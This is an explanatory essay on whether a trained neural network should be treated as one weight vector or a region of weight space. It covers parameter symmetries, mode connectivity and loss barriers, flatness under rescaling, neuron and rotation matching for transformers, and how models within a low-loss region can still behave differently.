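# Is a trained model a single weight vector or a basin of nearby solutions?

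## What would it mean for a trained model to be a region rather than a point?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. The program is short. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. With different weights, the same program can translate French or grade essays. A large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of weights. The full list, called the weight vector, is one point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight.

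A network with only two weights has a weight space we can draw. The network multiplies an input x by a weight a, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by a second weight b, so its output is b·max(0, ax). The middle step is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), one of the most common simple functions in neural networks, and the unit that performs it is a hidden neuron. The weight space is a plane, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis.

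Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number measuring how badly the network predicts a set of examples. Suppose the only example pairs the input 1 with the correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error, which for positive a is (ab − 1)². At the starting point (0.5, 1) the loss is 0.25. Gradient descent computes how steeply the loss changes with each weight, then changes both weights slightly to reduce it. One step takes the weights to (0.6, 1.05) and the loss to about 0.14. Many small steps end near (0.83, 1.20), where ab = 1 and the loss is zero. From (1, 0.5) the same procedure ends near (1.20, 0.83). Every point with positive weights on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss, and all of these points give the same function.

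Real training is far larger, and it is noisy because the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples, taken in random order. Engineers save the weights from time to time, and each saved vector is called a checkpoint. After training a model on a large, general body of data (pretraining), developers usually train it further on narrower data (fine-tuning), for instance to make a language model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and this moves the point again.

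Suppose a tester finds that one checkpoint refuses requests for help with weapons. The finding could be true only of those exact weights, or of the whole region of weights around them. This matters because developers keep fine-tuning, averaging and rounding models' weights after testing.

### Three candidates for "the model"

Everyday usage does not settle what "model" refers to. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) use the word for both a point in weight space and the network itself, and argue that what a fine-tuned network knows belongs to a region. The word could refer to at least three things: the exact weight vector, the class of all weight vectors that symmetries turn into one another, or a region of vectors that behave alike without being identical.

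A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. A network with two weights side by side, instead of in a chain, has such a symmetry. One hidden neuron computes max(0, ux), the other computes max(0, vx), and the output is their sum. With u = 3 and v = −1, the network returns 3x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. Swapping the neurons, so that u = −1 and v = 3, only reverses the order of the terms in the sum, so the output stays the same. But the points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are more than five units apart, and the point halfway between them, (1, 1), gives a different function, which returns 2x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones.

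The number of such copies grows quickly with the number of neurons. A layer of d hidden neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so ten neurons give about 3.6 million. Swapping neurons preserves the output whatever simple function they apply. ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. In the chain network, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have richer symmetries. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe multiplying one weight matrix in a transformer's attention mechanism by any invertible matrix and cancelling the effect by adjusting another.

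In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) conclude that the natural object is the equivalence class of weight vectors that represent the same network, rather than any single vector. On their view, quantities computed from raw weights may be artefacts of which vector is used to represent the network. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) similarly divides weight space into sets with identical predictions on given data and treats each set as one point.

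For questions about what a network outputs, that seems right. One technical difficulty, which Dong and Cheng acknowledge, is that vectors can compute the same function without any symmetry relating them. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any values. A more practical difficulty is that members of one class can come to compute different functions when they are trained further. In an experiment from *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the researchers rescaled a network's layers in the middle of training. The rescaling left the function unchanged but made the slopes of the loss steep, and the next training steps altered the function before it returned to nearly what it had been. Two weight vectors that produce identical outputs may therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

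The word "region" also fits a symmetry class poorly, because swapped copies lie scattered across weight space. The remaining dispute is between two views. On the point view, a claim about a model is about one exact weight vector and need not hold for its neighbours. On the region view, the claim is properly about a set of nearby weight vectors, and the stored vector is a sample from that set.

### Four meanings of "region"

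Researchers draw the boundary of a region in at least four ways.

- Two weight vectors share a region if some path of low loss, possibly curved, runs between them. This is mode connectivity.
- Linear mode connectivity is stricter: the straight line between the two vectors must have low loss throughout. The barrier measures how badly a pair fails, and equals the highest loss on the line minus the mean of the two vectors' own losses.
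- A region can be the surroundings of one vector that tolerate random noise. One adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and checks that the loss, or a test score, hardly moves.
- A local posterior is a probability distribution over weight vectors that favours low loss and closeness to the trained one. The region is then wherever most of the probability lies.

These tests can disagree, as the chain network shows. The points (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both have zero loss, as does every point on the curve ab = 1 between them. The straight line between them leaves the curve. At its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is about 1.56 and the loss about 0.32, so the pair passes the path test and fails the line test. Testing with noise distinguishes points that the path test groups together. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 at (1, 1), but at (10, 0.1), on the same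 connected curve, it doubles the output and raises the loss to 1. Samples from a local posterior around (10, 0.1) would have much lower loss than that, because the posterior selects for low loss and its samples spread along the curve, whereas Gaussian noise moves the weights equally in all directions and mostly off the curve.

Large networks show at least the first of these splits. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. For all but the smallest network, error on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing. Earlier work had found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained image classifiers, and Frankle and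 colleagues also expected such paths between theirs.

A basin is a region of weight space where a chosen measure stays nearly constant, so the same region can be a basin for one measure and not for another. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found flat-bottomed basins when they scored language models on whether generated answers were right or wrong. When they used the probabilities the models assigned to answers, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor.

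In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define a neighbourhood explicitly, using an anchor (the trained vector), a cost function and a threshold. The neighbourhood contains every vector reachable from the anchor in a straight line without the cost crossing the threshold. If the cost is the loss, a neighbour need only do well on the data. If the cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, a neighbour must give nearly the same outputs as the anchor, including its mistakes. This second condition is much stricter and usually more relevant to a claim about a particular behaviour.

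### The case for each view

Ordinary practice supports the point view. A developer stores one exact file, testers run it, and users get answers from it. A sharper argument is that a small, deliberately chosen change to the weights can do great damage. Chen and colleagues looked for the worst-case direction around several language models of seven to eight billion weights, meaning the direction in which a change of a given size damages a behaviour most. Even the smallest step they plotted in that direction wrecked the scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, while random steps of the same length left the scores almost unchanged. So testing the stored file, or even a thousand random neighbours, doesn't guarantee that a neighbour picked by an attacker will behave the same way.

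One argument for the region view is that nobody chose the exact final point, which depends on the order of the data and when the engineers stopped training. Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network on different data orders. Copies made at the very start could end up with a high loss barrier between them, but copies made somewhat later, still early in training, finished in one linearly connected region whatever the data order. By then the region was settled, and the data order affected only where in it each copy finished. If the developers had stopped an hour later, they would have shipped a different vector under the same name, and few people would call it a different model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) goes furthest in this direction, using experiments with random perturbations to support treating the outcome of pretraining as a distribution over weight vectors. The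 members of that distribution differ in which tasks they do well, so someone can take the region view without thinking that the whole region behaves the same.

Both arguments can be sound for the same network. Chen and colleagues, for example, found both tolerance of random noise and extreme fragility around a single set of weights. The two arguments are compatible because the one from data order is about changes that weren't aimed at the behaviour in question, while the one from the worst-case direction is about changes that were.

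### Why flatness depends on coordinates

Evidence for the region view often concerns flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. A long-standing idea is that flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on data outside the training set. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) make the main argument against also using flatness to measure how far a model extends as a region.

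In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). But this rescaling can change the curvature of the loss around the weights. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, and loss (ab − 1)², which is lowest wherever ab = 1. Along that curve, the total curvature, meaning the sum of the second derivatives in a and in b, is 2(a² + b²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), which is the same network rescaled by α = 10 and gives the same output for every input.

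Dinh and colleagues carried this through for three definitions of flatness then in use:

- If flatness is the volume of the connected area where the loss stays within some tolerance, every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and non-zero weights is infinitely flat, because the area can follow the rescaling curve for ever. The definition cannot rank anything.
- If sharpness is curvature, then any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent twin with as much curvature as one likes.
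- If sharpness is the highest loss within a small fixed distance, one can rescale until a whole layer lies within that distance of zero. The ball around the point then contains a network that returns a constant. In the picture, (10, 0) is only 0.1 away from (10, 0.1).

They could not find a similar construction for a version of the last definition that searches only a random subspace. They also pointed out, more generally, that relabeling the weights with new coordinates can change the shape of the loss surface almost at will while the available functions stay the same.

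This problem may be somewhat less serious than it first appears for networks produced by training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that sharpness spiked after the rescaling and then fell rapidly as training continued, which suggests that ordinary training would not stay at the rescaled points. This is a reason to trust comparisons between networks from similar training runs, but it does not help with a file that somebody has rescaled on purpose.

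Other researchers have tried to fix the flatness measure. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that flatness is consistent under a change of coordinates if one states the metric (the rule for measuring distance) and converts it too. This answers the relabelling argument, but they leave symmetries, including the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), to future work. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, measure distance by how much the network's predictions change, using the Fisher information matrix, and prove that rescaling does not change the resulting sharpness.

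The proof requires inverting that matrix, but Kristiadi and colleagues had already pointed out that the inverse does not exist for networks with more weights than they need. The chain network shows why, since moving along ab = 1 changes no prediction and the distance by this measure is therefore zero. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplified estimate they compute in practice is only approximately immune to rescaling. A more thorough remedy is to remove the symmetries before measuring anything. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) do this for transformers in *Hide & Seek*, and report that sharpness then correlates strongly with generalisation on text and image classification, where the usual measures had correlated only weakly.

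### Counting neighbours

None of this rules out the region view, but "the model is robust in its neighbourhood" is not yet a definite claim. A definite claim would specify the behaviour, the region, how neighbours are chosen, and the share of those neighbours in which the behaviour holds.

In the chain network, we can say a neighbour passes if its output on the input 1 is within 0.2 of the correct answer. If we choose neighbours by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to both weights, about 84% pass around (1, 1) but about 16% pass around (10, 0.1), even though both points represent the same function. If we instead give each weight noise with a standard deviation of 10% of its size, about 84% pass around both points. The difference between the points came entirely from the rule for choosing neighbours, so a percentage reported without that rule would hide the reason for the difference.

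Chen and colleagues give an example from a full-size model, the openly available language model Qwen2.5-7B. They measure its behaviour by its score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and sample neighbours in random directions at a noise scale of σ = 0.01. From this sample they infer, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of all directions leave the score unchanged. An attacker does not choose directions at random, so a rule that covers attacks has to consider the worst neighbour within a given distance. A share of 90%, or even 99.9%, does not show how that neighbour behaves.

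## Do separate training runs end in the same connected region?

If a developer trains the same network twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, the two runs end at weight vectors that lie far apart. The two models will usually score about equally well, but this doesn't show whether their weights belong to the same connected region. A claim about one region could cover every model the training procedure produces if all runs end there, but would cover only one run and closely related ones if each run ends in a separate region.

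### Finding a curved path

In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues connected independently trained image classifiers by curves along which the loss stayed low. Felix Draxler and colleagues separately did the same that year. Many researchers had previously pictured trained networks in isolated valleys.

Garipov's method keeps the two trained endpoints fixed and adds a third weight vector, the bend point, between them. The path runs straight from the first endpoint to the bend and straight on to the second. Training then changes only the bend. At each step the computer picks a random position on the path, measures the loss there on a batch of examples, and shifts the bend to reduce it. After many steps the average loss along the whole path has fallen. The researchers then check closely spaced points on the path, including on test data that played no part in training the bend. In the notation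 of Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, with endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ and bend θ_C, the path is

- (1 − 2λ)·θ₁ + 2λ·θ_C for λ from 0 to ½,
- (2 − 2λ)·θ_C + (2λ − 1)·θ₂ for λ from ½ to 1.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026), Draxler's method, AutoNEB, starts from the straight line and repeatedly inserts and optimises intermediate points until the chain reaches a low-loss region.

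In the chain network with two weights and loss (ab − 1)², a single well-placed bend in the path between two solutions removes nearly all of the barrier. On the straight line between the solutions (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), the loss averages about 0.17 and peaks at 0.32. With a bend at (1, 1), the average falls to about 0.008 and the peak to 0.016. Moving the bend slightly inwards, to (0.94, 0.94), lowers the average to about 0.003.

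### Measuring the barrier

For a straight line there is nothing to train, so one only has to measure the barrier. Writing L(θ) for the loss at θ, it is

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂), minus ½·(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)).

Two imperfectly trained versions of the chain network, (0.5, 1.8) and (2, 0.6), have losses of 0.01 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.025. At a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along the straight line between them, the loss is about 0.10, 0.25 and 0.21. Using only those points, the barrier would be 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225. The loss actually peaks at 0.263, a little past the middle, so the true barrier is 0.238. In practice, researchers measure barriers at a finite number of points, so they can miss a narrow peak.

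Some researchers calculate the barrier by subtracting an average of the two endpoint losses weighted by position on the line, rather than their plain mean. The choice matters when the endpoint losses differ. If the loss rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.6, the barrier is 0.2 with the plain mean and zero with the weighted average.

### Copies that share their early training

Most separately trained networks fail this test badly, but copies of one network pass it if they share enough of their early training. Frankle and colleagues tested how much is enough by varying k, the number of training steps before copying the network. They measured error, the share of wrong answers, instead of loss, and called the copies stable if error on the line rose by less than two percentage points.

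LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, was stable from the first step. ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, became stable once the copies had shared 2,000 of 63,000 training steps (about 3%), and VGG-16 became stable after 1.5%. Two networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, became stable later, ResNet-50 after 20% of training and Inception-v3 after 16%.

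Late copies have less time left to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run regardless of k. The results were indistinguishable from the first ones, so the pattern came from the state of the network when it was copied.

When a network becomes stable depends on whether stability is measured on training or test examples. On training examples, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any copying step tested.

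### Symmetries that hide a straight line

When two runs start from different random weights, part of the barrier between their solutions may come only from the order of their neurons. In the network with two neurons side by side, for example, swapping the neurons of one copy turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), and the barrier between the two copies vanishes. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that in wide enough networks, the neurons of one trained solution can nearly always be reordered so that a straight line of low loss connects it to another.

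Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers. A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds an update to it. Attention layers contain several heads working in parallel. In each head, the query and key matrices set how strongly one position in the text draws on another, and the value and output matrices set what information passes across. Feed-forward layers contain ordinary hidden neurons. This design has at least four kinds of symmetry:

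- The hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer can change places, as in simpler networks.
- The heads of an attention layer can change places, because the layer adds up their outputs.
- The whole residual stream can rotate. Between layers, a transformer rescales the stream by its overall size, which a rotation leaves alone, so rotating everything that layers write and counter-rotating everything they read changes no output.
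- Inside a head, only the product of the query and key matrices matters, so an invertible change to one cancels against the inverse change to the other. The same is true of the value and output matrices.

The third symmetry holds exactly for a form of rescaling called RMSNorm. Many models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, but one can rewrite these models to use RMSNorm without changing what they compute.

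The fourth is smaller in many current models because they use rotary position encoding to tell the transformer how far apart two words are. This encoding inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between the words, so an arbitrary invertible matrix no longer cancels. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside of special cases, the only changes that still cancel are ones that rotate and scale pairs of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, that reduces the freedom between queries and keys from 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers to 64.

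### Matching one model to another

Matching methods search one model's symmetry class for the member that best lines up with the other model. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed an influential version, weight matching, in 2022. It looks for the ordering of neurons that makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible, because neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably have similar functions. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is intractable, so the method solves for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the network. It needs no data. Weight matching removed the barrier between two very wide copies of ResNet-20, but a barrier remained between narrower copies.

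*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended weight matching to attention heads and rotations, then used the result as a starting point for learned matching, which trains the reorderings and the rotation. Each training step mixes the two models in nearly equal parts, measures the loss of the mixture, and adjusts the transformation to reduce it. The transformed model computes exactly the same function throughout.

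For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, plain mixing gave a barrier of 1.69. Weight matching reduced it to 0.36 and learned matching to 0.00. For small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35 with plain mixing, 1.57 with weight matching and 0.41 with learned matching. When the researchers allowed reorderings but not rotations of the residual stream, learned matching did no better than weight matching on the language models. Learned matching left the order of heads and neurons from weight matching almost unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. Most of the barrier that remained after weight matching apparently came from a slight misalignment of the stream.

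In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied the method to much larger models that other groups had trained and published. They added the symmetries inside heads and moved both models towards each other, whereas earlier methods moved only one. The table gives their results for the image classifier ViT-L and several pairs of language models. Language models are scored by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

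| Pair | Barrier before matching | Barrier after | Scores of the two models | Worst score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8% and 83.0% | 69.4% |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
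| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

Before matching, the accuracy of ViT-L on the line fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand categories. Matching keeps it above 69%, a large improvement but still more than 13 points below the weaker of the two models. Li and Shen describe the barrier at 160 million weights as near zero and those at billions as small, but the barrier for the largest Pythia pair is the same 0.18, which corresponds to a perplexity about 20% higher. Size alone does not seem to raise the barrier, and the training data may matter more. Each Pythia pair consists of one model trained on a large text collection called the Pile and one trained on a copy with duplicates removed. The two models in the 1.8-billion pair, whose barrier is three times as high, learned from different collections. Li and Shen also name starting weights and the course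 of training as possible reasons for OLMo's much higher barrier.

The line between the matched language models is nearly flat for predicting encyclopaedia text but clearly not for answering questions. Near the ends of the line, perplexity even drops well below that of either original. A mixture with nine parts of one 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and one part of the other scores 9.7, against about 13 for the originals. This is probably because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, the same kind of text they used to measure the barrier. The alignment uses symmetries, which leave the original models' outputs unchanged but can change those of the mixtures, so the mixtures in effect received some training on WikiText that the originals did not. The mixtures did much worse than the originals on other tasks. For the 410-million-parameter pair, accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science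 questions, was 60.0% for the matched mixture and 81.5% for the original model. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the mixture scored 55.7%, not far above guessing, and the original 66.4%.

### When the search fails

Tran and colleagues reached a more negative result than Li and Shen. They reset the weights of whole transformers, trained them again from different random seeds, and matched the resulting models. They found low-loss straight lines between the models on small datasets but not on ImageNet, WikiText-103 or two other large text collections, even after trying many orderings of the attention heads. They suggest that the loss surfaces of larger models on larger data may be too complex for such lines.

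The choice of method probably explains much of the disagreement. Tran and colleagues aligned the models by comparing weights, without using the loss. When Li and Shen tried weight matching alone, it barely helped them either. The barrier fell from 6.28 to 6.04 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia pair and rose from 4.99 to 5.65 for the 410-million-parameter pair. Li and Shen found low barriers only after they trained the alignment on the loss.

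A failed search is therefore poor evidence that no line exists, and Tran and colleagues give two reasons why this will remain true. A complete search would need a full list of a deep model's symmetries, which nobody has, and even with that list there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best one. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model. Yet in their experiments, transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for a pair of 160-million-parameter Pythia models. The same alignments were available in both cases, so the improvement came from a better search. A published barrier is thus closer to an upper limit on the lowest barrier that some alignment could achieve.

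### Other optimizers and other kinds of model

Most of this work compares models trained with the same method, but Zhang and colleagues varied the optimizer, the rule that uses the slopes of the loss to update the weights. They used AdamW, long the standard for large models, and Muon, a newer rule that spreads each update more evenly over the directions in a weight matrix. The resulting weights are visibly different, since a few directions dominate each matrix in AdamW models, while the strength is spread more widely in Muon models.

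Zhang and colleagues combined learned matching with a bend in the path between small GPT-2 models. For two AdamW models, the average barrier along a straight path after matching was between 0.26 and 0.45, depending on the text collection. Adding the bend reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.06. Pairs of Muon models behaved similarly. The researchers also found a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. Validation loss hardly changed along that path, staying between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points, but the internal structure of the weights changed a great deal, with the effective number of directions in a weight matrix rising from about 61 to about 140.

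They also proved that such a path need not exist in a narrow network. For a network with two hidden neurons and specially constructed data, the zero-loss solutions that fit AdamW's tendencies are disconnected from those that fit Muon's. Every path between the two sets, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½.

Yao and colleagues looked for low-loss paths outside classification and ordinary language modelling. They used a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs to captions. Their method uses no symmetries. It starts at one trained model and moves a few layers at a time slightly towards the other. After each move, it trains the network until the loss is low again or a set number of rounds has passed. For the diffusion model, this took 16,400 moves and 59 hours on one graphics card. NanoCLIP's training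 loss stayed below 0.09 along the whole path. AutoNEB, the method from 2018, had failed on the same pair of models, with a loss as high as 6.69, so a researcher using only AutoNEB would have concluded that the two were disconnected.

The walk stops close to the second model but doesn't quite reach it. The loss along its path is also low by some measures and not others. For the diffusion model, the training loss stayed below 0.04, but the test loss rose to 0.15 before ending near 0.04, and models from the middle of the path generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends.

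### A model at the centre

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Entezari's conjecture amounts to saying that trained solutions form a roughly convex set once we reorder their neurons. Since that often fails in practice, Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues proposed a weaker condition in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024). A star domain has at least one point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line inside the set, even if the other points can't be joined to each other this way. A starfish is roughly a star domain, because a line from its centre to the tip of any arm stays inside its body, even though a line between two tips does not.

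In the chain network, for example, suppose we accept any loss up to 0.02. The straight lines from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2) and from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) stay within that limit, but the straight line between (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) exceeds it.

To look for a central model, Sonthalia and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers separately, then trained one more network, the star model. At each step, they picked one of the 50 at random, picked a random point on the line from it to the star model, and changed the star model to lower the loss at that point. Once per pass through the data, they reordered the neurons of all 50 to match the star model again. Finally, they tested the lines from the star model to five other networks not used in its training.

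For the ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 0.38 between two ordinary models and 0.08 between the star model and an unseen one. The corresponding barriers were 2.91 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred categories, and 5.95 and 2.79 on ImageNet. Using more source models lowered the barriers to unseen models further. These results support the idea that some weight vectors are much more central than others, but they fall short of the conjecture, which requires barriers of about zero. The ImageNet barrier is still very large, and the ImageNet star model was also a worse solution than an ordinary model, with a training loss of 1.38 against 0.71. A longer search or a richer set of symmetries might close the gap, but this hasn't been tested.

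### How much a path shows

A low-loss path between two models is weakest as evidence that they are essentially the same model when the path is curved. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) consider models that reach the right answer by different mechanisms, such as one that recognises an object by its shape and another that relies on the background. They state a proposition, which follows from earlier mathematical work, that a continuous low-loss path joins even two such models if the network has enough surplus weights.

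A network with one hidden layer shows why. Suppose model A uses only the first half of the hidden neurons and model B only the second half, so that in each model the outgoing weights of the other half are zero. At A, the second half doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weights can move to B's values without changing the loss. Next, we scale A's outgoing weights by 1 − t and B's by t as t grows from 0 to 1, so the output is (1 − t) times A's output plus t times B's. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the loss of this blend is never higher than the same blend of the two models' losses. When t reaches 1, only B's neurons affect the output, and the first half's incoming weights can move to their values in B. If both models use the same half, B's neurons can first move to the empty half in the same way. In their proof for wide networks, Zhang and colleagues merge redundant neurons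 until each solution occupies at most half of the layer, then use the spare room in a similar way.

The construction works whatever A and B compute. A path between them always exists in a network with enough spare neurons, so finding one is very little evidence of how alike the two models are. At most it shows that the network has enough spare neurons, which narrow networks such as Zhang and colleagues' example may lack.

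Lubana and colleagues also tested the point with real networks. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, whose position revealed the picture's category. One classifier trained on these pictures came to rely on the box, and another, trained without boxes, ignored it. The researchers easily found simple curved paths of low loss between the two networks, but they found no straight path of low loss, even after reordering neurons.

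A straight line after matching is stronger evidence than a bent path, because the search has much less freedom. A bend point has as many adjustable numbers as the network has weights. For the pair of 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the rotation of the residual stream and the changes inside heads come to at most about 1.5 million numbers, or roughly 1% of the weights. None of these adjustments can alter what either original model computes. But the alignment is trained on a particular loss, and the drop in question answering shows that the resulting agreement can be narrow. It would take separate tests to tell whether models on such a line behave alike in other respects.

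Straight lines also do not divide models into separate regions. If curved paths join A to B and B to C, then a path joins A to C, so every model belongs to exactly one connected region. This does not hold for straight lines, which in the starfish connect both arm tips to the centre but not to each other. Learned matching may make this worse. Theus and colleagues cite work by Akira Ito and colleagues arguing that alignments trained on the loss can fit one pair of models so closely that combining the A-to-B and B-to-C alignments no longer aligns A with C. Under the straight-line test, "the same region" can therefore describe only a particular pair of models, or a particular centre and the models around it.

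Matching also connects the first model to a rearranged copy of the second, not to the second model's stored weights. Between the two stored Pythia files, each with a billion weights, the barrier is still 4.60, and perplexity rises from about 18 to about 1,760 halfway along the line. Someone who counts all symmetric copies as one model can say that the two runs ended close together, but they are far apart for anyone who adds noise to a stored file or averages it with another.

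## Do models in the same low-loss region behave the same?

A low loss limits how much a model's predictions can differ from the true probabilities, but only on average and only on data like the data used to measure the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, so the limit depends on the excess over that minimum. Suppose two models each have an excess of 0.02. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability each model gives to any set of next words is within √(0.02/2) = 0.1 of the true value, averaged over contexts. The two models are therefore within 0.2 of each other on average.

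This guarantee is weak for rare inputs. If one input in a million is a request for help with weapons, and the loss on such inputs rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, too little to show up as a barrier. On inputs that never occur in the data, the loss doesn't limit how much the models' outputs can differ. For example, if the earlier network with two neurons side by side, whose output is max(0, ux) + max(0, vx), has only one training example, which pairs the input 1 with the output 1, then the points (u, v) = (1, 0) and (1, −5) both have zero loss, as does every point on the straight line between them. But on the input −1, the output rises from 0 to 5 along that line.

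Even new examples of the same kind as the training data can reveal large differences. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, varying only the scale of the random starting weights. Networks at every scale fitted more than 99.5% of the training pictures, but average accuracy on test pictures ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the scale. A well-tuned training recipe removed the difference. The result is still a good reason to measure a region by loss on held-out data, which would at least separate these networks.

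### Clusters that match strategies

Loss on ordinary data sometimes indicates how models will behave on unusual data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

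A model can do well at this task by answering yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. This shortcut fails on "The nurse called the driver" and "The driver called the nurse". The HANS diagnostic set consists of pairs where such shortcuts fail. Models with nearly equal scores on ordinary examples can differ widely on HANS.

Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models by the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. It can detect bumps that the end-to-end barrier misses. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the end-to-end barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds the 0.4 at either end. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

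The researchers grouped models by this distance, using only the loss on ordinary examples, and found two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order and relied on shared words. Models in the larger one did better on pairs with reordered words but tended to use a different shortcut, based on grammatical structure. Cluster membership predicted performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. On a second task, recognising when two questions mean the same thing, the clusters again matched how well models handled scrambled word order. Models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as fine-tuning continued, so longer training would not have moved them to the other strategy.

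The clusters also differed somewhat in their scores on ordinary examples, so their models were not otherwise equal. Behavior also varied within each cluster. Models near the boundary behaved a little more like the other cluster, and on lines between two shortcut-using models, the loss on HANS was markedly lower than at either end. The shortcut-using cluster therefore contained models with lower loss on the reordered sentences than the ones fine-tuning had found, although their accuracy was not always higher.

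### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues generalized this kind of observation, conjecturing that two trained models are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line of low loss connects them, even after allowing for symmetries. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, a classifier that relies on an object's shape still performs well when the background changes, so it is mechanistically dissimilar to one that relies on the background.

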